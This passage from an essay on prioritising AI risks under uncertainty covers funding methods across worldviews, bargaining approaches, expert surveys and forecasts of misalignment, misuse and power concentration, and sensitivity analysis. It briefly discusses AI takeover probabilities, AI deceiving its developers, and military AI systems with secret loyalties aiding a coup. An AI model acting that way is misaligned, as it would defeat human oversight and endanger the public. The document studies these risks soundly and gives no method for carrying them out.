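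RAND's researchers usually define "good enough" as low regret, partly because officials do not want to look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, and explain why by comparing each set of probabilities to a voter. Suppose 60 per cent of voters want a mixture of taxes and subsidies and 40 per cent want only a tax. If the ballot has two versions of the mixture and its supporters split equally between them, the tax wins with 40 per cent. If voters can instead approve every option they find acceptable, most supporters of one mixture will approve the other too, and the tax no longer wins. This works only if each voter's standard stays the same when new options appear. A standard based on regret can shift, because regret is measured against the best available option. The same problem could arise in AI policy, where staged licensing could come in dozens of versions.

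A fixed standard also suits catastrophes better than regret does. Mogensen and Thorstad observe that if climate change made the Earth uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if they learned that nothing could have prevented it. In the world war example, every policy had a regret of at most 2 but a loss of at least 96. A government that considered only regret would have no reason to search for a policy outside the list that might prevent the war.

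There is little evidence that these methods improve long-term decisions. The methods are recent, and Mogensen and Thorstad note that nobody has yet been able to observe their long-term results. Existing studies look instead at how decision-makers use the methods and what they think of them.

Many Bayesians, who represent uncertainty with probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives, think that people should use their best estimates. The philosopher John Broome's advice on climate change is to stick with expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". One argument for this approach comes from Savage, who proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if they had probabilities, even if they never write them down. On this view, a government that refuses to estimate the chance of a dictatorship still acts on an implicit estimate when it chooses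 a policy.

Refusing to estimate probabilities can also discard useful knowledge. Savage, writing in the 1950s, imagined an even-money bet that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Minimax regret implies tossing a coin to decide whether to accept, though almost anyone at the time would have thought it wiser to bet against. In the three-policy table, minimax regret likewise favours licensing even if everybody agrees that the chance of power-holders abusing control is only 1 per cent, in which case a central project would have a lower expected loss.

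A policy that looks best under one rough estimate may be disastrous under another that is equally consistent with the evidence. This is a strong objection to relying on a single estimate, but people can still use a range of estimates to compare policies. Robalino and Lempert, for example, worked out which climate policy would be better at different probabilities of severe damage and of an economy in which technologies improve with use. Combining taxes and subsidies was better than a tax alone whenever both probabilities were moderate or high, so people who disagreed about the exact figures within that range could still support the same policy.

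## Dividing resources among worldviews

When people who disagree about AI risks can't find a policy they all support, a funder who takes several of their views seriously can still give each of those views a share of the money. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defended this approach in *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016). A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs about facts, moral values and how to handle uncertainty, which together favour one kind of giving.

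### One best guess or several

Karnofsky begins with the case against dividing. GiveWell had estimated that malaria prevention saved a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy had estimated that campaigns to free hens from cages achieved the equivalent of a year of hen life for one cent. Someone who values a year of hen life as much as a year of human life will think the campaigns 10,000 times better, while someone who thinks that hens do not suffer in a way that matters will think them worthless. Only a narrow range of values makes the two causes about equal, so one is probably far better than the other. A funder who wants to do the most good should then give everything to the cause it thinks is better. An investor who concentrated money this way might go bankrupt, but a funder faces no such penalty.

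Karnofsky's main reply is that returns diminish. Karnofsky guessed that in fields such as AI risk, ten times the money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose money seems to do five times as much good under one of ten worldviews as under any of the others. If a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the rest, an even spread does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good. Spending the whole budget on the best worldview does only 2 × 5 = 10. Concentrating the budget does more good if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others, and Karnofsky accepts that the argument would fail if the gap were several orders of magnitude.

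That calculation assumes a common scale of good. Karnofsky's argument for cases without one starts with people who have different values negotiating behind a veil of ignorance, before they know how much money each will have. They might agree that anyone who ends up vastly richer will support everybody's most important causes, up to the point where returns diminish. Under Karnofsky's guess about returns, the rich person would achieve about half as much for their own cause as they otherwise could, but each of the others would gain far more. Someone who mainly fears AI takeover, and doesn't know whether the next great fortune will belong to a person who fears only dictatorship, has good reason to accept. But the agreement is imaginary, so it can persuade only donors who already care about being fair to people with other values.

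Dividing resources also gives a funder option value, because a funder that hires specialists and builds up several fields can expand quickly in whichever one later looks most important. It can also advise donors who don't share its best guess. Karnofsky did not recommend the approach to someone giving $100,000 a year or less, or to anyone confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

*Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving's current statement, keeps the arguments from diminishing returns and flexibility but drops the one from the veil of ignorance. It relies mainly on the controversial view that worldviews have no shared scale. The organisation therefore divides money roughly according to how credible it finds each worldview, and says it has no precise formula.

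### Ways to set the shares

The simplest formula gives each worldview a share equal to the funder's credence in it, meaning how strongly the funder believes it. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) calls this Proportionality and contrasts it with maximising expected choiceworthiness, which weighs each moral theory's verdict by credence, just as expected value weighs outcomes by probability. Suppose a donor has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which a dollar does five times as much good when spent on deworming pills as on soup kitchens, and 40 per cent in a theory on which the reverse is true. Under Proportionality, the donor splits the money 60–40. A donor who maximises expected choiceworthiness gives everything to deworming, because each dollar moved there raises the credence-weighted average. Unlike Proportionality, this method also needs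 a common scale for the two theories.

In a moral parliament, each worldview gets delegates in proportion to the funder's credence in it, and the delegates decide how to spend the money. The outcome depends on their voting rule. Under approval voting, for example, each delegate votes for every option they find acceptable, so projects with broad appeal do well even if they are nobody's favourite.

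Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explore bargaining instead of voting in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019). They use a solution devised by the mathematician John Nash. For two worldviews in its basic form, it selects the option that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

where *u* is how good the option is according to each worldview and *d* is how good things would be without a deal. Multiplying the gains favours an even division: gains of 4 and 4 give 16, but gains of 2 and 6 give only 12. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also raise each gain to the power of the credence in that worldview, so that more credible worldviews have more influence. Changing the units in which one worldview measures value does not affect the result. An unlikely worldview therefore cannot take over the budget merely because it assigns astronomical stakes to its cause.

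Imaginary negotiators have no real fallback, so a bargaining approach has to assume one. It could assume that without a deal the funder would do nothing, hold a lottery weighted by credence, or give every worldview the worst result it could get, and these assumptions can lead to different bargains. In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked bargaining below a version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The published version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves open which is better.

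In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Harry Lloyd specifies what happens if worldviews don't reach a deal. He treats each worldview as owning a share of the decision-maker's money and working time, which it can trade with the others or use as it likes. Suppose one of Kathleen's worldviews favors donating more to global health and another favors having more people do climate research. The climate worldview can trade its money for more of her working hours, leaving both better off than under a simple split. The trade can fail if research jobs are full-time only, because the climate worldview's money may not be enough to buy all her hours. In that case, Kathleen works in software and divides her donations between the two causes.

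### How much the choice of method matters

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built tools that run these methods side by side. Its *How the Donor Compass model works* describes a donor with $10 million and two worldviews. Both give moral weight only to humans, including those in the far future, but one takes estimates of a fund's effects at face value and the other discounts the most optimistic outcomes. The donor has 20 per cent credence in the trusting view and 80 per cent in the sceptical one. If each worldview controls a share of the budget equal to its credence, $2 million goes to a biosecurity fund and $8 million to GiveWell. If the donor instead maximises expected choiceworthiness, the biosecurity fund gets all $10 million. It scores about 10³¹ under the trusting view, while GiveWell scores about 20,000 under the sceptical view, so multiplying the larger score by 0.2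 makes no practical difference.

The scores of the catastrophic-risk funds also depend on which attitude the donor takes. On the trusting view, both the biosecurity fund and the AI fund score positively, with biosecurity scoring about ten times as much. On the sceptical view, both scores are negative, and the AI fund's is about fifty times worse. The two views differ only in how much weight the donor gives to roughly the best 2.5 per cent of simulated outcomes.

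Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, tested more methods in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (Davis, 2025). With moral and factual beliefs held constant, global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk each received at least 75 per cent of the money under at least one method. Adding a pest control project to a list of nine projects substantially changed the result under the Borda method, which awards points according to each project's place in a ranking. Adding an option can also change the result under minimax regret.

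In an earlier exercise, Rethink Priorities used a parliament loosely based on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do the most good. Following the most credible theory favoured catastrophic risks, ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare, and bargaining spread the money widely. The projects were hypothetical and the researchers chose many of the scores by judgement, so the results show how sensitive the methods are, not where money should go.

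According to its *Methodology*, Rethink Priorities now averages the allocations from six methods, weighted by its confidence in each. This prevents any one method from determining the whole allocation. But somebody must still choose the weights, and the organisation's *Frequently asked questions* explains that it favours bargaining methods partly to stop one extreme view from taking over the budget.

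### Three worldviews about AI

Suppose a funder has 200 units of money and divides its credence among three worldviews, each of which treats one AI risk as dominant. It gives 50 per cent to the misalignment worldview, 30 per cent to misuse and 20 per cent to power concentration. These percentages are invented, and the projects it could fund come from the remedies described earlier.

| Dominant risk | Units | Projects it would fund | Policies it would promote |
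|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 100 | Research on alignment, robustness and AI control | A slower race, perhaps through a merger of developers |
| Misuse | 60 | Faster vaccines, outbreak detection, screening of DNA orders | Limits on open weights |
| Power concentration | 40 | Strong AI for courts, legislatures and the press | Open weights and no merger |

All three could support better security at AI companies, since weak security adds to all three risks. They could also support independent audits that look for more than one kind of danger.

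Most of the projects in the third column can go ahead together. Developing a vaccine faster, for example, doesn't weaken the courts. The exception is alignment research that makes AI more obedient, which could help a dictator. The funder could still give the misalignment worldview its full share, but direct the money towards robustness and control.

It is less clear that credence should set the shares here. Lloyd defends proportional budgets for uncertainty about morality but thinks they look like a bias when the uncertainty is about facts. Many investors put four-fifths of their savings into bonds if their provider happens to offer four bond funds and one stock fund. The three AI worldviews disagree both about values, such as how bad a dictatorship would be compared with AI takeover, and about facts, such as how likely AI is to deceive its developers. A funder who is unsure only about the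 facts can average the probabilities and spend each dollar where it lowers expected loss most. Diminishing returns may still lead to a mixture, but the shares would depend on what the money achieves as well as on how credible each worldview is.

### Spending that cancels out

The policies in the last column are harder to combine. Suppose the funder spends the misuse worldview's 60 units campaigning to restrict open weights and the power concentration worldview's 40 campaigning against restrictions. The net push is 20 units towards restriction, and the other 80 cancel out. The funder could have bought the same push for a fifth of the money. In general the waste is twice the smaller budget, so two equal budgets would achieve nothing. Real campaigns may not cancel so exactly, since they can reach different officials or bring new facts to light.

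Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a donor who is evenly torn between wanting more happy people to exist and thinking it wrong to create anyone. If the donor splits the money between fertility treatment and contraception, the two grants undo each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that the donor should instead give everything to malaria nets, which are good under both theories, though not the best option under either.

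If we apply their numbers to open weights, each worldview gains 10 points from a unit spent on its own campaign, loses 10 from a unit spent on the opposing campaign and gains 3 from a unit spent on security.

| Use of the 100 units | Value to the misuse worldview | Value to the power concentration worldview |
|---|---|---|
| 60 for restriction, 40 against | 200 | −200 |
| 20 for restriction, 80 on security | 440 | 40 |
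| 12 for restriction, 88 on security | 384 | 144 |
| All on security | 300 | 300 |

Both worldviews prefer each of the last three rows to the first. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' version of Nash bargaining, each worldview's fallback is to spend its own budget, and the result is roughly the third row. If the fallback were for the funder to do nothing, the same formula would put everything into security. The misuse worldview does better in the third row because, without a deal, its larger budget would win the contest.

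If both sides withdraw 40 units, the push towards restriction stays at 20, so both gain as long as the security work has any value. The misuse worldview will give up its whole campaign only if a unit of security is worth more than 2 points to it. If AI companies already spend all they usefully can on security, the 80 units have to go to something else both worldviews value.

A single funder can carry out such a deal by funding neither campaign. Separate funders would need an enforceable contract, because each would do better by its own standards if it kept campaigning, whatever the other did. They would also have to watch for outside money, because the misuse funder would have reason to abandon the agreement if AI companies kept lobbying for open weights after both funders withdrew.

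Another repair is a rule against harming other worldviews' aims. Without one, the power concentration worldview may have to pay the misuse worldview to hold back from campaigns that harm its aims. Lloyd describes a similar trade with someone who knows embarrassing things about you. If the law lets that person gossip, you can offer money for silence. Lloyd counts this in favour of markets, because the gossip will accept only if the money is worth more to them than telling the story. The same freedom is less attractive inside a funder's budget, partly because a worldview could plan a harmful campaign just to be paid for cancelling it.

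A strict rule would remove that temptation but give every worldview a veto. The power concentration worldview could block research on obedience, and the misuse worldview could block support for any release of weights. The funder could instead forbid only campaigns aimed directly at another worldview's policies. That would allow the obedience research but keep the funder out of the dispute over open weights, even if that dispute mattered more than anything else it could fund.

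### Policies that cannot be divided

A government cannot split a release decision between two worldviews. A compromise that looks even can also be worse than either side's preferred option. In one of Kaczmarek and colleagues' examples, rescuers have enough bricks to block only one of two flooding mineshafts. If they divide the bricks, the animals in both shafts die. Similarly, a government that merged only half of its AI developers might get both a powerful state-backed project and a continuing race.

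One solution is to draw lots for who decides, giving the advocates of each worldview a chance equal to the credence in it, and to let them make a deal before the draw. In the earlier example, one minister prefers a central AI project and the other prefers wide distribution. If they tossed a coin between those policies, each would expect a loss of 49.5. Each expects a loss of only 44.5 from staged licensing, so both would rather agree on licensing than toss the coin.

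The ministers agree on licensing only if the supporter of the central project has between about a 41 and a 66 per cent chance of winning. Above that range, that minister prefers the lottery, and below it, the other minister does.

If they can't agree, the government could actually hold the lottery, but few people would want to settle the control of advanced AI by chance. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about randomising even in simpler cases. Their alternative is to choose the option most likely to win the lottery. But if one worldview has 80 per cent of the credence and another has 20, the larger would win every separate dispute between them, and the smaller would lose the influence that a proportional budget was supposed to give it.

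Bargaining over several decisions at once may serve the worldviews better than bargaining over each separately. In an example that Kaczmarek and colleagues take from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, two moral theories conflict on two choices, but the stakes are high for each theory on only one of them. A joint bargain can settle each choice in favor of the theory for which it matters more, whereas separate bargains amount to two coin tosses. In AI policy, the most important models might be those that can help design a virus under the misuse worldview, and general-purpose models under the power concentration worldview. A joint bargain could then restrict the biological capabilities and leave other open weights unrestricted.

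The result depends on which decisions go into the package. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest including every plan that the decision-maker can settle on now. Governments often can't settle both halves of a bargain together, because different agencies are responsible for them or one decision comes years later. The side that gets its half first may then refuse to deliver the other half.

### What funders do

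Coefficient Giving's four worldviews cover global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and animal welfare. Misalignment, misuse and power concentration could all come under global catastrophic risk, so dividing money among the four worldviews settles how much goes to preventing catastrophes but not how to split that amount among the three AI risks. In 2016 Karnofsky could largely avoid choosing between worldviews because Open Philanthropy had enough money to make every grant that met its standards. Having enough money can remove the need to choose between research grants, but not between policy campaigns that oppose each other.

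Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund, which opened in May 2026, uses a more explicit method. Its launch announcement describes a model with 14 worldviews and an assumed budget of $200 million. The fund's first round distributed more than $700,000 (Webster, *Cross-Cause Fund*). The model compares AI with biological and nuclear risks, so it comes closer to the choice between misalignment and misuse. However, Rethink Priorities warns that small changes in how it divides extinction risk among the three can shift a significant part of the allocation. On its *Cross-Cause Fund* page, Rethink Priorities says it is less confident in the split among catastrophic-risk funds than in the rest of the allocation.

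That comparison largely omits power concentration. A dictatorship need not cause extinction, and Rethink Priorities is still studying whether it can add a fund for protecting democracy within the legal limits on charities. The model also doesn't fully capture how one grant affects another. Rethink Priorities thinks this problem may matter most for AI, where several groups try to influence policy in the same countries and one bad intervention could damage the others' prospects.

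## Expert surveys and forecasts of the three risks

The examples so far have used invented probabilities. Researchers have published estimates for all three AI risks, but they asked different people different questions. Their estimates of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 range from less than 0.1 per cent to more than 20 per cent.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The most direct comparison of the three risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The team, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds.

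The study covered 24 AI risks over the next five years. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody takes further measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These are the average probabilities they gave to the catastrophic level for five of the risks:

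| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

The first figure for misalignment is approximate because it is calculated from a reported fall of 8 points, to 9 per cent. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual.

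In this study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions". But an expert could have given the same answer while expecting a cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody.

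### Why the ranking is weak

These figures don't establish which of the three risks is largest. The intervals for weapons and power centralization mostly overlap, and both include the estimate for misalignment. The intervals also measure only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how wrong the experts might be.

Experts answered only for fields they said they knew, so a different group rated each risk. Of these experts, 84 said they had expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, 80 in power centralization and 125 in misalignment. A gap of three or four points could simply reflect who works in each field. When all the experts could choose up to three risks that worried them most, 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5 per cent chose power centralization. Misalignment was not among the five most common choices.

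The categories don't match the three risks very well either. "Power centralization" includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert might have been thinking of extreme inequality rather than a dictator. "Weapons and cyberattacks" ranges from crimes by individuals to governments' autonomous weapons. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from both malicious people and misaligned systems, so that row may include part of the risk of AI takeover.

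The severity scale also complicates the measurement of power concentration risk. It classes the breakdown of democratic institutions and an authoritarian takeover as "severe", one level below "catastrophic". For democratic norms, only global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in counts as catastrophic. An expert who was sure that AI would help someone overthrow one democracy could therefore have given most of the points to "severe". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in may be closer in badness to 100 million deaths than to one million. Multiplying these probabilities by a single severity for "catastrophe" would hide that difference.

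The team also did not ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen. If weapons, power centralization and misalignment were independent, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.79 × 0.82 × 0.83, or about 46 per cent. It could be as low as 21 per cent if the two less likely catastrophes occurred only alongside the most likely one, or as high as 56 per cent if no two occurred together.

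Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the pragmatic measures vague, and accept that experts may have imagined different ones. This makes the estimates hard to compare. With pragmatic measures, the estimate for misalignment falls by nearly half and the one for power centralization by about two-fifths, but this does not necessarily mean that effort does more good against misalignment. An expert on weapons might have imagined tight limits on access to models, while an expert on power centralization imagined competition law that opened access up. The 12 per cent and 11 per cent figures may therefore depend on policies that no government could carry out together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about side effects, so they have no estimate of how much any remedy for one risk would raise another.

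### Who is exposed and who should act

Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it. AI users and other affected members of the public received median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but responsibility ratings of only 2 or 3 for most of them. Developers of general-purpose AI received responsibility ratings of 4 or 5, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Suppliers of computing power and data were rated the least vulnerable. Among 14 sectors of the economy, the experts considered information, finance and national security the most exposed.

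The same division exists in other dangerous industries. Engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing nuclear accidents, though the public would suffer most from one. But according to Saeri and colleagues, AI lacks a developed system of standards, enforcement and liability to make the responsible parties act. A developer that slows down to work on safety loses business, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Saeri and colleagues therefore want regulation, liability or compulsory insurance to make developers bear more of the cost of the harm they cause.

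That solution works less well for power concentration, because most of the likely coup plotters that Davidson and his co-authors identify belong to the organisations that the Delphi experts would hold responsible for preventing it. A government can fine a company for releasing an unsafe model, but another institution has to restrain the government.

### Lower figures from forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records on shorter-term questions. One round, in May and June 2026, asked for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. The answers depended on how fast AI progressed up to 2030. These are the median expert's estimates, from the Forecasting Research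 Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. AI agents already do more than assist, so the slow scenario looks increasingly out of date. Even in the rapid scenario, the estimate for 2030 is about a twentieth of the Delphi figure for weapons and cyberattacks.

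Saeri and colleagues attribute the lower figures in earlier tournaments to a stricter definition of catastrophe, which required about 800 million deaths rather than one million. Forecasters in those tournaments put the risk by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. The money threshold in the Delphi study widens the gap further. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the institute's median expert expects $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progress is slow. At that rate, total reported losses would pass $100 billion well before the end of 2030. AI would be responsible for only part of this, but an expert who added up losses over five years could reach the catastrophic level without expecting any single disaster.

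Definitions probably don't explain everything. The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance of happening by 2050 and a one-in-four chance by 2031. The one-in-four figure may be conditional on such an event happening eventually, in which case the chance by 2031 is about 16 per cent rather than 25. The Delphi panel's 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks is similar, although its threshold of a million deaths is far higher than the institute's 50. However, the Delphi definition includes intangible harms that the institute's question leaves out.

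Part of the remaining difference may arise because the Delphi figures are means and the institute's are medians. If nine people say 1 per cent and the tenth says 91 per cent, the median is 1 per cent but the mean is 10. The answer format may also matter, because someone who has to divide 100 points among five levels may put a few on each. An even split would give catastrophe 20 per cent.

The institute's question about mass deaths excludes a bloodless dictatorship and an AI takeover that kills fewer than one person in ten. Mass death could therefore be unlikely even if losing control of the future is likely.

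### Experts and superforecasters

Experts know more about the technology, but people who think AI is harmless seldom specialize in its dangers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that worried experts may also be more willing to answer surveys about AI risk, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Superforecasters have shown they can predict events over shorter periods, but that skill may or may not help them forecast an event that has never happened.

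In 2022 the institute gathered 169 experts and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A commenter on a later survey calculated that the middle 90 per cent of these estimates ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent, after excluding seven people who answered zero.

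By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. This gives little reason to prefer one group's view of the distant future. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risk. The Institute hopes to test this as more answers arrive by 2030.

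The two groups agree more on some risks than on others. In 2026 the median superforecaster considered the smaller AI disaster more likely than the median expert did, at 70 per cent against 62. The institute's chief executive reports in a forum discussion, *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, that the groups have so far been fairly close on the biological and cyber risks of AI. This suggests that the choice of which group to trust matters less for misuse than for AI takeover.

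The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 participants who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other. Both then looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds most. The answer to one of the best questions was expected to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one.

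The sceptics and the concerned group were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what will happen this century, so a government that delays an irreversible decision until 2030 in the hope that forecasters will agree by then may learn less than it expects.

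*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Choosing the right expert would therefore not remove the uncertainty.

### Coups and lasting autocracy

Estimates of the chance of human takeover are harder to compare, because researchers have often measured something broader or milder. In its 2026 survey, the institute asked experts how many of the world's ten largest economies would be rated authoritarian in 2040 on the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. China and Russia already are. The median expert expected little change overall, but gave about a 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight democracies would become authoritarian if AI progressed rapidly.

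The 25 per cent figure is an estimate of democratic decline in a world with powerful AI, and the decline need not involve a coup or be permanent. A government that weakened the courts and lost power ten years later could count, but a lasting takeover of the United States alone would not, because the threshold is two countries. The figure could therefore be much too high or much too low as an estimate of human takeover.

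In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson uses history to assess how likely coups are. He distinguishes military coups, in which officers seize power, from executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the checks on the office one by one. Established democracies have very rarely suffered military coups, but they look less secure against executive ones. Davidson cites Venezuela, which had been a democracy for several decades before it became an authoritarian state.

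Exclusive access to powerful AI, and AI that replaces officials and soldiers, could change that record. Replacing soldiers could matter most in countries such as the United States, where Davidson thinks their loyalty to the constitution makes their help very hard to get. Historical rates could therefore be too low for the future, but forecasters cannot tell from history by how much.

The answer also depends on how military AI behaves in a crisis. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with the secret loyalty of only 10 per cent of the systems if the other 90 per cent did nothing when it was unclear who was in charge. The plot would be much less likely to work if those other systems defended the lawful government. A forecaster who looked only at how many systems a plotter was likely to control would miss this difference.

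### People who work on the risks

In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. The answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. In the discussion of the results, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35 per cent.

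The attendees' priorities depended on more than the size of the risk. Forty-three of the 59 wanted people working on existential risk to put more effort into preventing human takeover with AI. On average, the attendees leaned slightly towards less effort on misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected AGI after 2032. One respondent said their answers reflected which problems seemed most neglected. Another wanted less effort on AI-assisted bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, whereas the danger of an authoritarian state was more likely to come from those agencies.

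A commenter objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them widely read memos arguing for more work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that the memos about aligned AI were popular because attendees voted for them. Either way, 59 people at one meeting cannot represent everyone who studies AI risk.

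Well-known individuals have also given estimates, often called p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists Dario Amodei at 10 to 25 per cent, Elon Musk at around 20 and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99. Depending on who is speaking, "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, so identical numbers may refer to different outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI whose own estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, calls such figures wild guesses based on "gut feeling".

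The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, describes its survey of 111 national security professionals in *AI and the Future of National Security*. In part of the survey, respondents compared the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe with the level at which they would reconsider pushing for American leadership in AI, without being asked for a number. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 per cent of them thought the probability was already at or above that level.

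This is close to asking whether a risk has passed its break-even probability, and it is more useful for a decision than a p(doom) with no policy attached. But the answer combines an estimate of the risk with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. One official might put the probability of catastrophe at 30 per cent and tolerate 20, while another puts it at 2 per cent and tolerates only 1. Both would be among the 61 per cent, but evidence that the risk was really 10 per cent would change only the first official's answer.

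## How the preferred policy changes with the estimates

Estimates of AI risk differ widely, so a policy based on any one of them could be a mistake, but not every disagreement about them affects which policy is preferred. Sensitivity analysis tests whether changing the inputs to a calculation changes the preferred option. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to comparing policies, asks officials to do this at least for the option they prefer. It also asks for switching values, which show how much an input would have to change before that option was no longer worth choosing. A break-even probability is one kind of switching value.

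### Changing one estimate

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) describes an imaginary project called Willow, whose benefits exceed its costs by £582,000. If equipment costs 40 per cent more than forecast, the net benefit falls to £432,000, so equipment costs would have to rise by about 155 per cent to eliminate it. The initial investment of £2 million would have to rise by only 29 per cent, to its switching value of £2.582 million. An official with time to check one forecast should probably check the investment.

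The same method works on the invented loss table used earlier, in which a government chooses between a central AI project, staged licensing and wide distribution of strong models. Let *p* be the probability that power-holders abuse control, and split the rest equally between the states in which alignment is hard and attacks are easy. The expected losses are:

- central project: 20 + 70*p*
- staged licensing: 42.5 + 2.5*p*
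- wide distribution: 75 − 65*p*

The central project is best when *p* is below 1/3, licensing is best between 1/3 and about 0.48, and wide distribution is best above that. Two ministers who put *p* at 0.05 and 0.30 don't need to settle their disagreement, because both should choose the central project. If their estimates were 0.32 and 0.35, they should choose different policies even though they nearly agree about the risk.

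Real survey figures fall close to one of these switching points. Saeri and colleagues collected Delphi estimates from 272 experts for misalignment, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization. If the government weights the three states by these estimates, the central project has an expected loss of 41.8 and licensing 43.1. Licensing becomes the better choice if the estimate for power centralization rises from 18 per cent to about 20, which is well inside its 95 per cent interval. With the experts' estimates for a world that takes pragmatic measures, the two policies have the same expected loss. The estimates are too imprecise to settle a choice this close. The survey's categories also only roughly match the table's states, and its catastrophes can happen together, so these results are not an argument for either policy.

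### Changing two estimates together

The table gives the central project a loss of 90 if power-holders abuse control. That figure is a judgement about how bad the abuse would be, and people disagree about it as much as they do about *p*. The next table shows which policy is best as this loss and *p* change.

| Project's loss under abuse | Central project best | Licensing best | Wide distribution best |
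|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | below 0.52 | never | above 0.52 |
| 70 | below 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.48 | above 0.48 |
| 80 | below 0.39 | 0.39 to 0.48 | above 0.48 |
| 90 | below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.48 | above 0.48 |
| 100 | below 0.29 | 0.29 to 0.48 | above 0.48 |

(The figures in the last three columns are values of *p*.)

Licensing is never the best policy if the central project's loss is below about 69. For someone who estimates *p* at 0.4, licensing is best if the loss is 90, and the central project is best if it is 60. Severity can matter as much as probability, though public arguments about AI risk are mostly about probability.

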